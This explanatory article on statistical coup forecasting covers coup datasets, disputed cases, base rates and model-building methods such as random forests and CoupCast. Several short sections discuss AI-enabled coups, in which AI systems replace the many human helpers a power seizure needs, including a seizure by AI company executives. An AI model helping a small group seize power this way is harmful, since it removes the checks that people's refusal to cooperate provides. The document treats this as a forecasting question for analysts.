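# Coup Forecasting Models and How AI Adoption Could Be Added to Them

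## What a coup forecast predicts, and why AI might change it

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal attempt by people inside the state, usually soldiers, to remove the country's leader. Coup forecasters estimate how likely such an attempt is in a given country over a given period. They match a record of past coups with data on each country's economy, politics and armed forces, then fit a statistical model to find the conditions under which coups were more common. The model gives a probability for every country, including those that have never had a coup.

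Coups became more frequent again after 2020, which revived interest in these models. Two newer questions are whether AI could let a small group take power with fewer helpers than past coups needed, and whether forecasts from a model fitted to those coups would reflect the change.

### The events in question

Many researchers use the definition of a coup attempt from Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne, two political scientists who keep a public list of coups since 1950. Their paper *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting head of government or state. "Open" means that somebody has to make a visible bid for power. In Benin on 7 December 2025, armed men in uniform announced on state television that they had suspended the constitution and taken control. The government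 had regained full control by the next day, but the announcement was enough to count as a coup attempt.

Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 kept him out of office for three days, so their coup counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne admit that the one-week threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters got the government they wanted, because outsiders can check dates but rarely motives.

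In a self-coup, a sitting leader moves illegally to stay in office or to take over the powers of other institutions. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea tried this on 3 December 2024, when he declared martial law and banned the National Assembly from meeting. Its members met anyway and voted 190 to 0 to lift the decree, and he complied within hours. Powell and Thyne removed 52 self-coups from their list of candidate events because nobody in a self-coup is trying to unseat the leader. A model fitted to their data therefore doesn't estimate self-coup risk.

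An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group in which AI systems do work that would otherwise need the cooperation of many people. None has happened yet. The term describes the means, so it overlaps with the other terms. Generals could use AI against a president, a president could use it against a parliament, and the executives of an AI company, who hold no state office, might conceivably use it against both. Only the first case would meet Powell and Thyne's definition.

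Other groups use different definitions. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois, for instance, includes conspiracies, which make up 281 of its 1,161 events since 1945.

### Reading the probability

A coup forecast gives the probability of a coup attempt in one country over one period, usually a year or a month. Researchers call these units of data country-years or country-months. If a model gives a country a 4 percent chance of a coup attempt next year, that year's outcome alone would not show whether the model was right.

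The test requires many cases. Researchers collect all the country-years to which the model gave about a 4 percent chance of an attempt and check whether roughly one in 25 had one. Among 500 such country-years, they would expect 20 with an attempt, but chance alone could easily produce anything from about 11 to 29, so the model may pass even if the true rate is 3 or 5 percent. Measures of accuracy instead assess whether the countries that had coups ranked above those that did not.

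A forecast also does not identify what will set off a coup. In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) deliberately leave triggers out of their model because they consider them close to random. Their example is the July 2023 coup in Niger, reportedly triggered by the firing of the head of the Presidential Guard. A model can instead detect the conditions in a country under which such a dispute turns into a coup.

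The length of the period changes the number a great deal, and readers often trip over it. Let *p* be the risk of an attempt in one month. The chance of getting through that month without one is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through twelve such months in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself twelve times. So

annual risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^12.

With a monthly risk of 1 percent, the chance of a year without an attempt is 0.99^12, or about 0.886, so the annual risk is about 11 percent. Adding the monthly risks gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high because it counts a year with attempts in two different months twice. The error is small at low risks, but at 5 percent a month, adding gives 60 percent and the formula gives 46 percent.

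The formula assumes that the risk is the same every month and that one month's outcome doesn't affect the next. Neither assumption is exactly true. Burkina Faso had two successful coups in 2022, in January and September, and it would be strange to treat them as unrelated. If the monthly risks differ, the chance of a year without a coup is the product of the twelve monthly chances of no coup. A 1 percent forecast for January doesn't give the risk for June, so it amounts to 11 percent for the year only if the risk stays the same.

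### How often coups happen

Whether 11 percent a year is high depends on the base rate, the share of country-years in which an attempt occurs. Cebotari and colleagues counted 491 attempts in Powell and Thyne's list, in 97 countries between 1950 and 8 September 2023, of which 49.8 percent succeeded. Attempts peaked at 18 in 1966 and averaged 12 a year over the 1960s, when coups were common in Latin America and many African states were newly independent. The average fell to 3 a year in 2010–19, the lowest of any decade, then rose to about 4 a year between 2020 and September 2023, when all but one of the 15 attempts were in sub-Saharan Africa.

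Dividing by the number of countries turns these counts into rough base rates. Three attempts a year among some 190 countries is about 1.6 percent per country-year, or one country-month in 750. Four a year is a little over 2 percent. The world of the 1960s had far fewer independent states, perhaps 120 on average, so 12 attempts a year meant something like 10 percent. A country with an 11 percent annual risk today thus stands at about seven times the base rate of the 2010s, and roughly where the average country stood in the 1960s. (These figures are slightly too high, since a country-year with two attempts counts only once.)

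Coups are unevenly distributed. About half the world's countries have never had one, while Bolivia has had 23 and Argentina 20. Of the countries that have had a coup, around 80 percent have had more than one. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 46.5 percent of all attempts since 1950 and 70.7 percent of those since 2000. Close to 92 percent of attempts took place under autocratic governments.

Income also matters. Cebotari and colleagues put the average probability of at least one coup at 28 percent for countries in the poorest fifth and below 5 percent for those in the richest. A coup probability means little without knowing the period it covers, and the 28 percent can hardly be annual. Thirty countries at that rate would have had coups in more than 600 country-years since 1950, which is more than all the attempts on record.

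### The attempts of 2025 and 2026

The IMF count stops in September 2023. In October 2025, after weeks of youth-led protests in Madagascar, an elite army unit called CAPSAT ousted President Andry Rajoelina, and Colonel Michael Randrianirina replaced him. On 26 November, officers in Guinea-Bissau deposed President Umaro Sissoco Embaló, three days after an election that both he and his main opponent claimed to have won. The officers promised a one-year transition, but on the first anniversary of the coup they postponed the elections to November 2028, according to the Associated Press' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). Benin's failed coup attempt followed on 7 December 2025. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) describes two coups and a foiled one within eight weeks as a new development even for Africa's recent history.

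The next attempt came in Niger on 29 August 2026, against General Abdourahamane Tchiani, who had taken power in a 2023 coup. Soldiers fought forces loyal to him across the capital, Niamey, for several hours. The political scientist Salah Ben Hammou, in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), traces the revolt to junior officers and frontline troops who were bearing the losses of a war against jihadist groups and had little say in how it was fought. Dozens of soldiers were killed or arrested, according to a state television broadcast cited in AsiaOne's *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026).

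That headline raises a real doubt, because a mutiny over conditions at the front counts as a coup attempt only if the soldiers are also trying to remove the leader. Powell and Thyne tentatively listed Niger as an attempt on their data web page the same day and announced that they would substantially revise the whole list. Niger's appears to be the most recent attempt as of early December 2026.

Alleged plots have been more common. Nigeria's defence minister said that suspects were on trial over a 2025 plan to overthrow President Bola Tinubu (Premium Times, *Nigeria*, 2026). In November 2026 Uganda's army arrested its former deputy chief, Peter Elwelu, and accused him of planning to destabilise part of the east of the country. The government had not yet substantiated the accusation when Africanews reported the arrest (*Uganda arrests former deputy army chief over 'subversive activities'*,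 2026). Neither case would enter Powell and Thyne's list, which excludes plots partly because news coverage of them is patchy and partly because governments have reasons to invent them.

Even open coup attempts are hard to count. In a December 2025 analysis carried by allAfrica, Ben Hammou and Powell counted 11 successful military takeovers in Africa since 2020 and called Benin's the fifth failure. A news agency's list published by Modern Ghana the same week has ten successes. It omits Chad, where the army installed Mahamat Déby in 2021 after his father, the president, died. Powell's earlier tally, reported by Index on Censorship, already has five failures in 2021–23, so Benin's would be at least the sixth. In a year with four attempts, a discrepancy of one is a quarter of the total.

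The evidence that the base rate is rising is weaker than the headlines of late 2025 suggested. If the four attempts described here are the only ones that end up listed for 2025 and 2026, the rate for that period is about two a year, which is below the average of the 2010s. Much of the impression of a surge comes from three of the attempts falling close together.

Researchers disagree about what causes such clusters. Ben Hammou and Powell argue that would-be plotters watch how earlier coup-makers fare and may wait years before they act. Iraq's Free Officers, for example, staged their coup in 1958, six years after the Egyptian officers who inspired them. Ben Hammou and Powell concede that comparisons across countries offer little firm evidence of contagion, and the political scientist Naunihal Singh attributes regional clusters to conditions that neighbouring countries share, such as insurgency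 and weak states. Forecasters have to take a position on this to decide whether a coup next door should raise a country's estimated risk.

### Why AI might matter

Coups have always depended on people's cooperation. In 1962 Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, tried to take power and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Tchiani survived in 2026 because enough soldiers stayed loyal and, according to allAfrica's *Mali*, because Russian troops helped them. Some researchers expect AI to weaken this constraint, and the research organisation Forethought argued this at length in a 2025 report. If AI systems could do enough of the guarding, surveillance and administration that a new ruler needs, fewer people would have to agree to a seizure of power, and fewer could stop it by refusing to cooperate.

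The argument is a conjecture about future capabilities, and no recorded coup provides direct evidence for or against it. But it would matter to forecasters even if it were only partly right, because the most advanced AI is concentrated in rich countries, which existing models rank among the least likely to have a coup. AI could also raise the risk of one kind of coup while lowering the risk of another. Security forces that rely on machines might protect a president from his officers, making an ordinary coup less likely, but also make it easier for him to carry out a self-coup.

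### From counting coups to an assessment that includes AI

Assessing these risks for each country starts with deciding which events to count, since every later number depends on that choice. The next steps are to build a model that links those events to data on each country and to test it on coups that weren't used to fit it. Many plausible predictors fail this test and have to be dropped.

Annual data on income or government type cannot show that a crisis has begun this week, so forecasters also need event records and news. Self-coups need separate treatment because the standard coup lists exclude them.

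The assessor must then judge how far past coups are a guide to AI-enabled ones, and find ways to measure three things in each country: how far the government has adopted AI, how much the security forces rely on autonomous systems, and who has access to the most capable models and the computing hardware that runs them. The assessor must also choose how to weight these measures against ordinary coup risk, and that choice can change which countries rank as most vulnerable. The ordinary part of the score can be tested against several hundred past coup attempts, but there are no such cases for the AI part, so the assessor has to look for indirect checks.

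## Deciding which events count as coups

The data for a coup model labels each country-year 1 if the event list includes a coup and 0 if it doesn't, and the model estimates risk from the conditions associated with the 1s. It therefore estimates the risk of whatever the list's compilers counted as a coup. If they included arrests of alleged plotters, a high score partly reflects the likelihood of such arrests.

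### Three lists

Powell and Thyne pooled 14 earlier datasets to get 2,141 candidate events from 1950 to 2006. After merging duplicates, they had 1,259, and they rejected about 800 of these. The rejected events included 171 for which they found no evidence that anything had happened, 167 that involved no open attempt to take power, 153 cases of rebel or insurgent fighting, and 43 popular protests. After a search of news coverage up to 2010, they had 457 attempts.

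The insiders who stage a coup can be civilian members of the government as well as soldiers. Foreign powers may help but may not carry out most of the coup themselves. Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians overthrew Mohammad Mosaddeq, although they had CIA backing. The fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 doesn't count because the Tanzanian army drove him out. Moves against institutions other than the chief executive don't count. In December 1964, South Vietnam's generals dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders but kept the president in office, so Powell and Thyne excluded the event.

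The IMF economists' count of 491 attempts comes from Powell and Thyne's list and ends in September 2023. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation on irregular transfers of power, reports 245 successful coups from 1950 to 2024. Powell and Thyne update their list within days of an event but wait a week before classifying the outcome.

The Cline Center defines coups more broadly. Its list covers attempts to overthrow any branch of a national government, so a move against a parliament can qualify. It also includes more kinds of perpetrators. *List of coups and coup attempts*, a draft by the Wikipedia editor SamuelRiv that reproduces the centre's categories, includes rebels who have broken with the government and "dissidents" such as former officials, legislators and civilians. The Cline Center requires at least two sources for each event and usually publishes a new version each January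 or February. The February 2026 version starts in 1945 and has 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The list labels each event by type, so users can exclude the conspiracies.

*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) introduced Colpus, a dataset that also records who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and their relationship to the regime. Its definition, which is close to Powell and Thyne's, requires security personnel or civilian officials to take at least one concrete, observable and illegal step to seize executive power, so plots without such a step don't count. The data in the first version ended in 2019, and John Chin has since extended them. In allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem Isn't Restricted* (October 2025), he put the total at 601 attempts since 1946, of which 299 succeeded.

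Colpus lists 110 more attempts than the IMF economists found in Powell and Thyne's list. It covers four more years at the start and about two more at the end, but those years could account for all of the extra attempts only if coups had been more than twice as frequent in the late 1940s as in the 1960s. Part of the difference must therefore come from how the compilers judged individual events.

Smaller lists serve narrower purposes. For example, *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) classifies 474 coups from 1950 to 2020 by whether a civilian or a soldier led them and, for soldiers, by the leader's rank.

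### Five disputed cases

The rules matter most where people disagree about whether there was a coup. In the table, "listed" and "not listed" are based on what the compilers have published, while "fits" and "doesn't fit" are interpretations of their rules.

| Event | Powell and Thyne | Colpus | Cline Center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, November 2017 | Fits | Listed, by inference | Fits |
| Tunisia, July 2021 | Doesn't fit | Not listed | Fits |
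| Haiti, March 2024 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit | Unclear |
| Madagascar, October 2025 | Fits | Listed | Fits |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Fits, unless staged | Fits, unless staged | Listed |

In 2017 Zimbabwe's army confined President Robert Mugabe to his home and denied on television that it was staging a coup. He resigned within a week, as parliament began to impeach him, and a Zimbabwean court then ruled that the army had acted lawfully. The case is doubtful because the army's action may have been legal. Powell and Thyne don't count political pressure as a coup, such as when a Thai general bluntly advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. Holding a president in his house goes well beyond advice, and a court ruling made under the new rulers is weak evidence that the act was legal. Colpus appears to include the case. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (Chin and Kirkpatrick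 2023) names the nine African countries that had never had a coup attempt since independence, and Zimbabwe is not among them, probably because of the events of 2017.

Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, dismissed his prime minister and suspended parliament in July 2021. Because he already held office, this was a self-coup under Powell and Thyne's rules and is not counted as a coup. Chin and Kirkpatrick list all eleven African coup attempts between August 2020 and November 2022, none of them in Tunisia. The Cline Center has a category for self-coups, which it calls auto-coups, and it labelled the attack on the United States Capitol on 6 January 2021 both an auto-coup and a "dissident coup". A model fitted to Colpus would therefore treat Tunisia in 2021 as a country-year without a coup, while one fitted to the Cline Center's list probably would not.

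Haiti's prime minister, Ariel Henry, was abroad in March 2024 when armed gangs attacked prisons and the airport in the capital and demanded that he go. Foreign governments also pressed him, and he agreed to resign. This does not count as a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition or Colpus's because the gangs were not part of the state, although their demand for his removal was open, violent and successful. It is a matter of judgement whether the gangs resemble the Cline Center's rebels, who must have broken with the government. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook* (2018), which documents another list, puts resignations under duress amid public discontent in a separate category and does not count them as coups.

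Madagascar is easier to classify, although its new ruler, Colonel Randrianirina, said that the High Constitutional Court had ordered him to take over. His military council had announced a day earlier that it was suspending that court, and Chin takes this as evidence against the claim. He compares Madagascar with Nepal, where protesters brought down the government in September 2025 while the army stayed in its barracks. Colpus records no coup in Nepal because the army neither joined the protests nor threatened the prime minister.

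How to classify the takeover in Guinea-Bissau depends on whether it was staged, which outsiders may never establish. After the takeover, a close ally of deposed president Umaro Sissoco Embaló became prime minister. Chin reports in The Conversation's *Guinea-Bissau's military takeover highlights the nation's sorry history of coups* that opposition groups and some West African leaders claimed Embaló had staged the coup to go on ruling by proxy. If they are right, nobody tried to unseat the leader, and the event belongs with self-coups. Powell and Salah Ben Hammou nevertheless treat it as a real and successful coup in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*, and a Council on Foreign Relations commentary calls it a "ceremonial coup" but still includes it in the total.

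The Cline Center mislabelled the takeover as a conspiracy in the version it published on 10 February 2026 and corrected the label a week later. Anyone who downloaded the data during that week and excluded conspiracies would have missed the takeover.

### What the choice does to a model

If there have been about 150 independent states on average since the late 1940s, Powell and Thyne's 491 attempts amount to roughly 4.4 per 100 country-years and Colpus's 601 to about 5. The Cline Center's realized and failed coups amount to about 7.2, or 9.6 with conspiracies. The share of country-years with an event is a little lower on each list because some had two. Logistic regression, a common statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces forecasts whose average equals the share of positive cases in the data used to fit it. Switching from Powell and Thyne's list to the Cline Center's, without conspiracies,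 would therefore raise the average forecast by some 60 percent even if the actual risk of coups stayed the same.

Counting rebel takeovers and moves against parliaments as coups can change which predictors seem to matter and how countries rank, as well as how high the forecasts are. These events probably come from different kinds of country than other coups do. Rebel takeovers happen where there are civil wars, and moves against parliaments happen only in countries that have one.

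A broader list of events gives a model more positive cases, which makes its estimates more stable. But 880 events of several kinds may be less useful for modeling military coups than 491 of one kind.

The modeller must also choose between attempts and successes. The two are linked by

risk of a successful coup = risk of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds.

If a country has a 4 percent risk of a coup attempt and an attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, its risk of a successful coup is 2 percent. A model fitted only to successful coups has about half as many cases to learn from, and it mixes the conditions that lead people to attempt a coup with those that help it succeed. The two sets of conditions can differ a lot. In Chin's data, coups succeed 85 percent of the time when nobody threatens force and less than 40 percent of the time when more than 1,000 people die. The distinction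 also matters for AI, because machines that replaced human helpers could raise the odds of success without increasing the number of attempts.

Counting only coup attempts by soldiers can skew a dataset toward successes. Powell and Thyne point out that civilians in government often start a coup and the army then decides whether it succeeds. A soldiers-only dataset would miss many of the attempts that the army refused to back, such as Mamadou Dia's in Senegal.

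Coups can also appear in the data used to predict them. Powell and Thyne found 38 events that they consider coups in the Uppsala/PRIO data, a widely used dataset of armed conflicts. A model that uses those data to measure civil war would sometimes "predict" a coup from a record of the same coup.

### Missing failures and invented plots

A failed coup is easier to miss than a successful one, because it doesn't change the country's leader and may be over quickly. Before dawn on 31 March 2021, an air force unit in three armed vehicles attacked Niger's presidential palace and fled after about 30 minutes of gunfire. The attackers made no public statement, and Chin and Kirkpatrick knew of no public trial. The army quietly dismissed six officers over the attack more than a year later. In a country with fewer reporters, the attack might have gone unreported or been mistaken for terrorism.

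Powell and Thyne, who relied heavily on Western news archives, checked for this bias by examining the events that earlier scholars had listed but that they could not verify themselves. The share of unverified events was highest in the regions that Western media cover least, but neither the regional differences nor the trend over time was statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test leaves out attempts that no scholar had recorded.

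The growth of the Cline Center's list is another hint that compilers have missed more failed coups than successful ones. The list had 1,000 events up to the end of 2023 and has 1,161 now. Realized coups rose by 7 percent, failed attempts by 16 percent and conspiracies by 37 percent. Most of the additions came from checking Colpus and the events that Powell and Thyne had discarded, though some reflect looser rules rather than new discoveries. If the missing failures are concentrated in countries with a weak or censored press, a model will rate those countries as safer than they are.

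Plots have the opposite problem, since governments invent some of them and outsiders often can't tell which. In one of Powell and Thyne's examples, Haiti's government arrested eight senior police officers in October 2000 over an alleged plot. Nobody had moved against the government, so it was impossible to tell whether anyone would have.

If a dataset leaves out plots, a country whose security service catches every conspirator early will look as safe as one where nobody conspires. If AI improves surveillance, more would-be coups may end in arrests, and the number of recorded coups would then fall whether or not fewer people wanted one. It therefore makes sense to record plots as a separate series and not count them in the outcome being forecast.

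### Choosing a list

1. Write down in one sentence who must act, against whom, and whether a failed attempt counts. For insiders trying to remove a leader, start with Powell and Thyne or Colpus. Moves by the leader need separate data on self-coups.
2. Check the dates and the pace of updates. A monthly forecast needs a list that changes within days of an event, which favours Powell and Thyne. A yearly assessment can use any of the three.
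3. Save a copy of the list with its version number and download date, because a revision such as the one Powell and Thyne have planned can change the results by itself.
4. Read the entries for the last five years, and for every country that matters to the assessment, against the rules. Record each change and the reason for it.
5. Fit the model on attempts, with conspiracies left out, and estimate the chance of success separately if the assessment needs it.
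6. Run the same model on a second list, with the same predictors, countries and years. Powell and Thyne against Colpus shows how much depends on coders' judgement, since the definitions nearly match. Powell and Thyne against the Cline Center's realized and failed coups shows how much depends on the definition.
7. Compare the two rankings as well as the probabilities, which will differ simply because the base rates do. If a country is among the ten most at risk on one list and in the middle of the other, look up the events behind the gap before publishing either score.

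## Building a country-level coup model

The modeller builds a table with one row for each country and period. Each row contains the 1 or 0 from the event list and predictors such as income, type of government or the leader's years in power. An algorithm finds patterns that separate the 1s from the 0s, and the modeller applies them to the coming period.

Three models illustrate the steps. CoupCast, which the nonprofit One Earth Future ran from 2016 to 2021, estimated coup risk every month. The political scientists Andreas Beger and Michael Ward published annual forecasts and described their method in Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017*. The IMF model by Cebotari and colleagues is also annual.

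### Units, lags and leaks

CoupCast uses leader-months rather than country-years or country-months. Each row describes one leader in one month, so the inputs change as soon as the leader does. Splitting years into months produces twelve times as many rows but no additional coups. The extra rows help only if some predictors change from month to month, as leaders and election dates can, whereas income and infant mortality figures come out once a year.

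The predictors in each row must describe the country before the period starts. After soldiers overthrew Mali's elected president in August 2020, One Earth Future changed its coding of Mali from a presidential to a transitional military government (*Version Notes*, 2021). If Mali's row for 2020 used the year-end coding, the algorithm would link military government to coups, even though here the coup came first. Beger and Ward, like the IMF economists, prevent this by lagging the predictors one year, so the row for 2020 holds predictors from 2019.

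Data leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date gets into the predictors. It makes a model look accurate in tests and then fail in real use, and lagging the predictors doesn't prevent all of it. Predictive Heuristics gives the example of Ghana, where a coup in 1966 led to elections in 1969. If a modeller added a column for the number of years until the next election, Ghana's entry for 1965 would be four. Nobody could have known that in 1965, because the election happened only as a result of the coup. Beger and Ward left elections out partly for this reason. A safer column would use only elections that the government had already announced.

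Later corrections to the data are a less obvious source of leakage. In August 2020 One Earth Future reported 156 corrections to its election records, and in February 2021 it changed Nicaragua's government type, effective from December 2020. A modeller who uses today's file to test a forecast for January 2021 is therefore using a classification that the coders had not yet made. Testing each forecast on a copy of the data saved at the time avoids this problem.

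Publication delays cause a similar problem. A forecast issued in January 2017 needs economic figures for 2016, which statisticians have not yet finished. Beger and Ward filled some of these gaps with the previous year's values. CoupCast's team did the same for infant mortality until May 2019, then began to project each country's rate from its own past trend. Testing on complete historical figures therefore slightly overstates how well a model will forecast when it has to run on estimates.

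### Missing rows

Beger and Ward's complete dataset would have had about 9,500 country-years between 1960 and 2016. They had about 6,700 after removing rows with missing predictor values and a few countries that later broke up. This also removed about 30 percent of the coup attempts, leaving 306. The main cause of these losses was missing World Bank data, mostly on income per person.

The gaps are not random, since many are in small island states and others are in former colonies in the 1960s and 1970s, which Predictive Heuristics describes as just the places where one might expect a military coup. Dropping those former colonies removes some of the most informative cases. Starting later, as LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* does in 1980, probably reduces the gaps but discards the decade with the most attempts.

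Modellers can fill gaps instead. Beger and Ward did this only where a series lacked a few values, fitting a curve suited to each variable, such as a straight line for population. They rejected multiple imputation, a standard method that draws plausible values from patterns in the whole dataset, because it can put an absurd jump in the middle of one country's series. Their own approach can leak a little information from later years when it fills a gap from the values on both sides.

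Cebotari and colleagues used algorithms that handle missing values, which allowed them to cover 192 countries. Such an algorithm can send all the rows that lack a value to whichever side of a split fits the past data better. This keeps every row, but missing data can itself become a predictor, since poor and war-torn states publish less.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability:

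log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of a coup attempt, *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds, and each *x* is a predictor. The algorithm chooses the weights, *b*, that make the record of years with and without coup attempts as likely as possible.

Suppose, for illustration, that *x*₁ is 1 for countries with a recent coup and 0 for others, and that its weight is 1.1. Since e^1.1 is about 3, a recent coup roughly triples the odds. A country with a 2 percent risk has odds of 0.0204. Tripling the odds gives 0.061, a risk of 5.8 percent. The same tripling would raise a 30 percent risk to 56 percent.

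The tripling applies equally to rich and poor countries unless the modeller adds a term for the combination. Dozens of predictors have hundreds of possible combinations, and a model with that many terms can fit chance patterns in the data. Lasso regression, one of Beger and Ward's two methods, reduces this risk by penalising large weights. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which removes those terms from the model.

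### Trees and forests

A decision tree sorts rows by a series of yes-or-no questions. Take an invented set of 1,000 country-years, 30 of them with a coup attempt, and ask whether the country had a coup in the last ten years:

- The answer is no for 800 rows, and 10 of them had an attempt, so the risk is 1.25 percent.
- It is yes for 200 rows, and 20 of them had an attempt. The tree then asks whether the economy shrank.
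- It shrank in 50 of those 200 rows, with 10 attempts (20 percent), and grew in 150, also with 10 (6.7 percent).

In this tree a shrinking economy raises the risk only in countries with a recent coup. Nobody had to specify that combination in advance.

To choose a question, the algorithm tries the available predictors and cut-off points and keeps the split that produces the most uniform groups. A common measure is Gini impurity, 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of rows with a coup. It is zero when all the rows in a group have the same outcome. The impurity of the 1,000 rows is 0.058 before the first question, and the average for the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.056 after it. Because coups are so rare, even a question that separates a 10 percent risk from a 1.25 percent risk barely improves the score.

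A tree that keeps splitting will eventually put each past coup in its own tiny group, so it will fit the past perfectly but forecast badly. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging many trees (1,000 in the IMF model). Each tree is trained on a random sample of the rows, and each split can choose from only a random subset of the predictors, so the trees make different mistakes that partly cancel out.

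XGBoost, the other method Cebotari and colleagues tried, also combines many trees but builds them one after another. It fits each new tree to reduce the remaining errors and penalizes complicated trees.

### Why 600 coups are not many

CoupCast had about 600 positive cases, according to the newsletter article *Predicting Regime Change*. That is more than Powell and Thyne list, so the team must have counted differently or used a longer record. It is still a small number for a flexible model, because seven yes-or-no questions divide the data into 128 groups, with fewer than five coups per group on average. In the invented tree above, the group with the highest risk had 10 attempts in 50 rows, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 percent.

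The 600 cases also contain less information than 600 unrelated ones would. Bolivia and Argentina account for 43 of the attempts in Powell and Thyne's dataset, and much of what preceded one Bolivian coup also preceded the next. Many cases are also old, with four times as many from the 1960s as from the 2010s.

Splitting coups into types leaves even fewer cases of each. Beger and Ward modelled successful and failed coups separately, with 149 successes and 157 failures in their data. Cebotari and colleagues had 293 coups for 55 predictors, or about five per predictor. An old and disputed rule of thumb for regression is to have at least ten. Random forests and penalized regression can work with such ratios, but they don't increase the number of coups available to learn from.

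A predictor with a short history is even harder to use. Beger and Ward could include mobile phone and internet use because both had spread over two decades with dozens of coups. A measure of government AI use that starts in 2020 would be blank for most of the table, and Powell and Thyne list only about twenty coup attempts since then.

### Rolling the training window forward

Modellers test a forecast on rows of data that they did not use to fit the model. Picking those rows at random works badly for countries, because Mali in 2011 looks much like Mali in 2012. If one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the test partly repeats a case the model has already fitted. Random picks also allow a model to forecast 1995 using data from 2005.

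Rolling the window forward means each model is tested only on years after those it was trained on. Cebotari and colleagues trained each algorithm on 1970–2009 and tested it on 2010–11, then trained it on 1970–2011 and tested it on 2012–13, and so on until they trained it on 1970–2017 and tested it on 2018–19. The training set grows each time, so it always includes all the coups from 1970 up to the test period. Some modellers drop the oldest years as they add new ones, to keep up with changes in what leads to coups, but there are so few coups that losing any is a serious drawback.

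Cebotari and colleagues used the same five windows to choose settings, such as how many splits a tree may have. They tried 100 rounds of settings and kept those with the best average score across the windows. The random forest beat XGBoost. Trying that many settings on the same test years picks out some that did well by luck, so those years no longer give a fair test. The team therefore set aside 2020–22 until they had made their choices.

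Beger and Ward combined the two approaches in their 2017 edition. They tuned their models on random samples from 1960–2006, then tested them on 2007–16.

Many modellers also combine several models into an ensemble. The simplest way is to average their probabilities, as Beger and Ward did with their lasso regression and random forest. The average performed about the same as the separate models, but they kept it because it made adding new models easier.

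### CoupCast

Curtis Bell created CoupCast at One Earth Future, along with REIGN (Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance), the dataset it used. Clayton Besaw and Matthew Frank took over when Bell moved to maritime security. In 2019 The Economist's *How to predict a coup* called CoupCast perhaps the most rigorous quantitative forecast of sudden regime change.

REIGN starts in January 1950. By April 2019 it had more than 130,000 leader-months, covering over 2,300 leaders in 201 countries, according to One Earth Future. It records leaders' characteristics, the dates of past and upcoming elections, election results and the type of government. *The Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance Dataset (Regime data)*, the documentation for an archived copy, lists 16 types: two kinds of democracy, ten of autocracy and four of provisional or broken-down rule. REIGN adapted these from a scheme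 by political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, but its coders could change a country's type during one leader's rule, as they did for Jerry Rawlings in Ghana. They also added governments that lasted less than a year.

CoupCast's team combined these records with data on the economy, infant mortality, rainfall and political violence, then fitted a random forest and a set of regressions. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, the team first fitted the regressions to data from 1950 to 1974 and predicted 1975. It then added those predictions to the data, refitted the regressions to predict 1976, and repeated this up to the present.

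A generalized additive model then combined the predictions of the forest and the regressions. It works like a regression, except that each input can have a curved effect, so it can give the forest more weight at some levels of risk than at others. It has to be fitted to predictions for years that the first models had not used. A forest predicts its own training data much more accurately than new data, so fitting to predictions for the training years would give the forest too much weight. The combined forecasts were much more accurate than those from the forest or the regressions alone.

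Because the rows describe leaders, the team could also estimate the risk under a different leader. Powell and Besaw's *Elections and Coup Risk in Zimbabwe One Year after the Coup d'État* compared the winner of the 2018 election, Emmerson Mnangagwa, with his defeated rival, Nelson Chamisa. Over nine months, Mnangagwa's estimated risk fell almost to the level before the 2017 coup, while Chamisa's hypothetical risk stayed around the 90th percentile. The comparison reflects which kinds of leader faced more coups in the past, so it is weak evidence of what Zimbabwe's army would have done if Chamisa had won.

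The monthly estimates also reflected the election calendar. In *Understanding Coup Risk in Guinea-Bissau* (2019), Powell and Besaw expected the country's risk to peak around that year's elections and then fall substantially if the presidential vote went smoothly.

Country forecasts combine into a regional one the same way monthly risks combine into an annual one. In December 2018, Besaw and Frank (2018) reported a 55.5 percent chance of at least one attempt in Africa in 2019 and an 81 percent chance worldwide. If attempts in different countries are independent, 81 percent corresponds to about 1.7 expected attempts, a little over half the average for the 2010s. An attempt in Gabon followed within weeks. The Conversation's *The coup in Gabon surprised everyone* discusses why forecasts had missed it.

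A high risk estimate cannot show whether a reported plot was real. On 17 May 2022 Mali's military government announced that soldiers had tried to overthrow its leader, Assimi Goïta, a few days earlier. Ten people were reportedly in detention, but observers doubted the story because it was vague and nobody had seen troops move. *Reflecting on Coup Risk in Mali*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, summarises an analysis by two University of Central Florida researchers, who noted that CoupCast showed a significant coup risk in Mali that month. Mali's history of coups and its military rule had raised the estimate, so it would have been just as high if Goïta had invented the plot.

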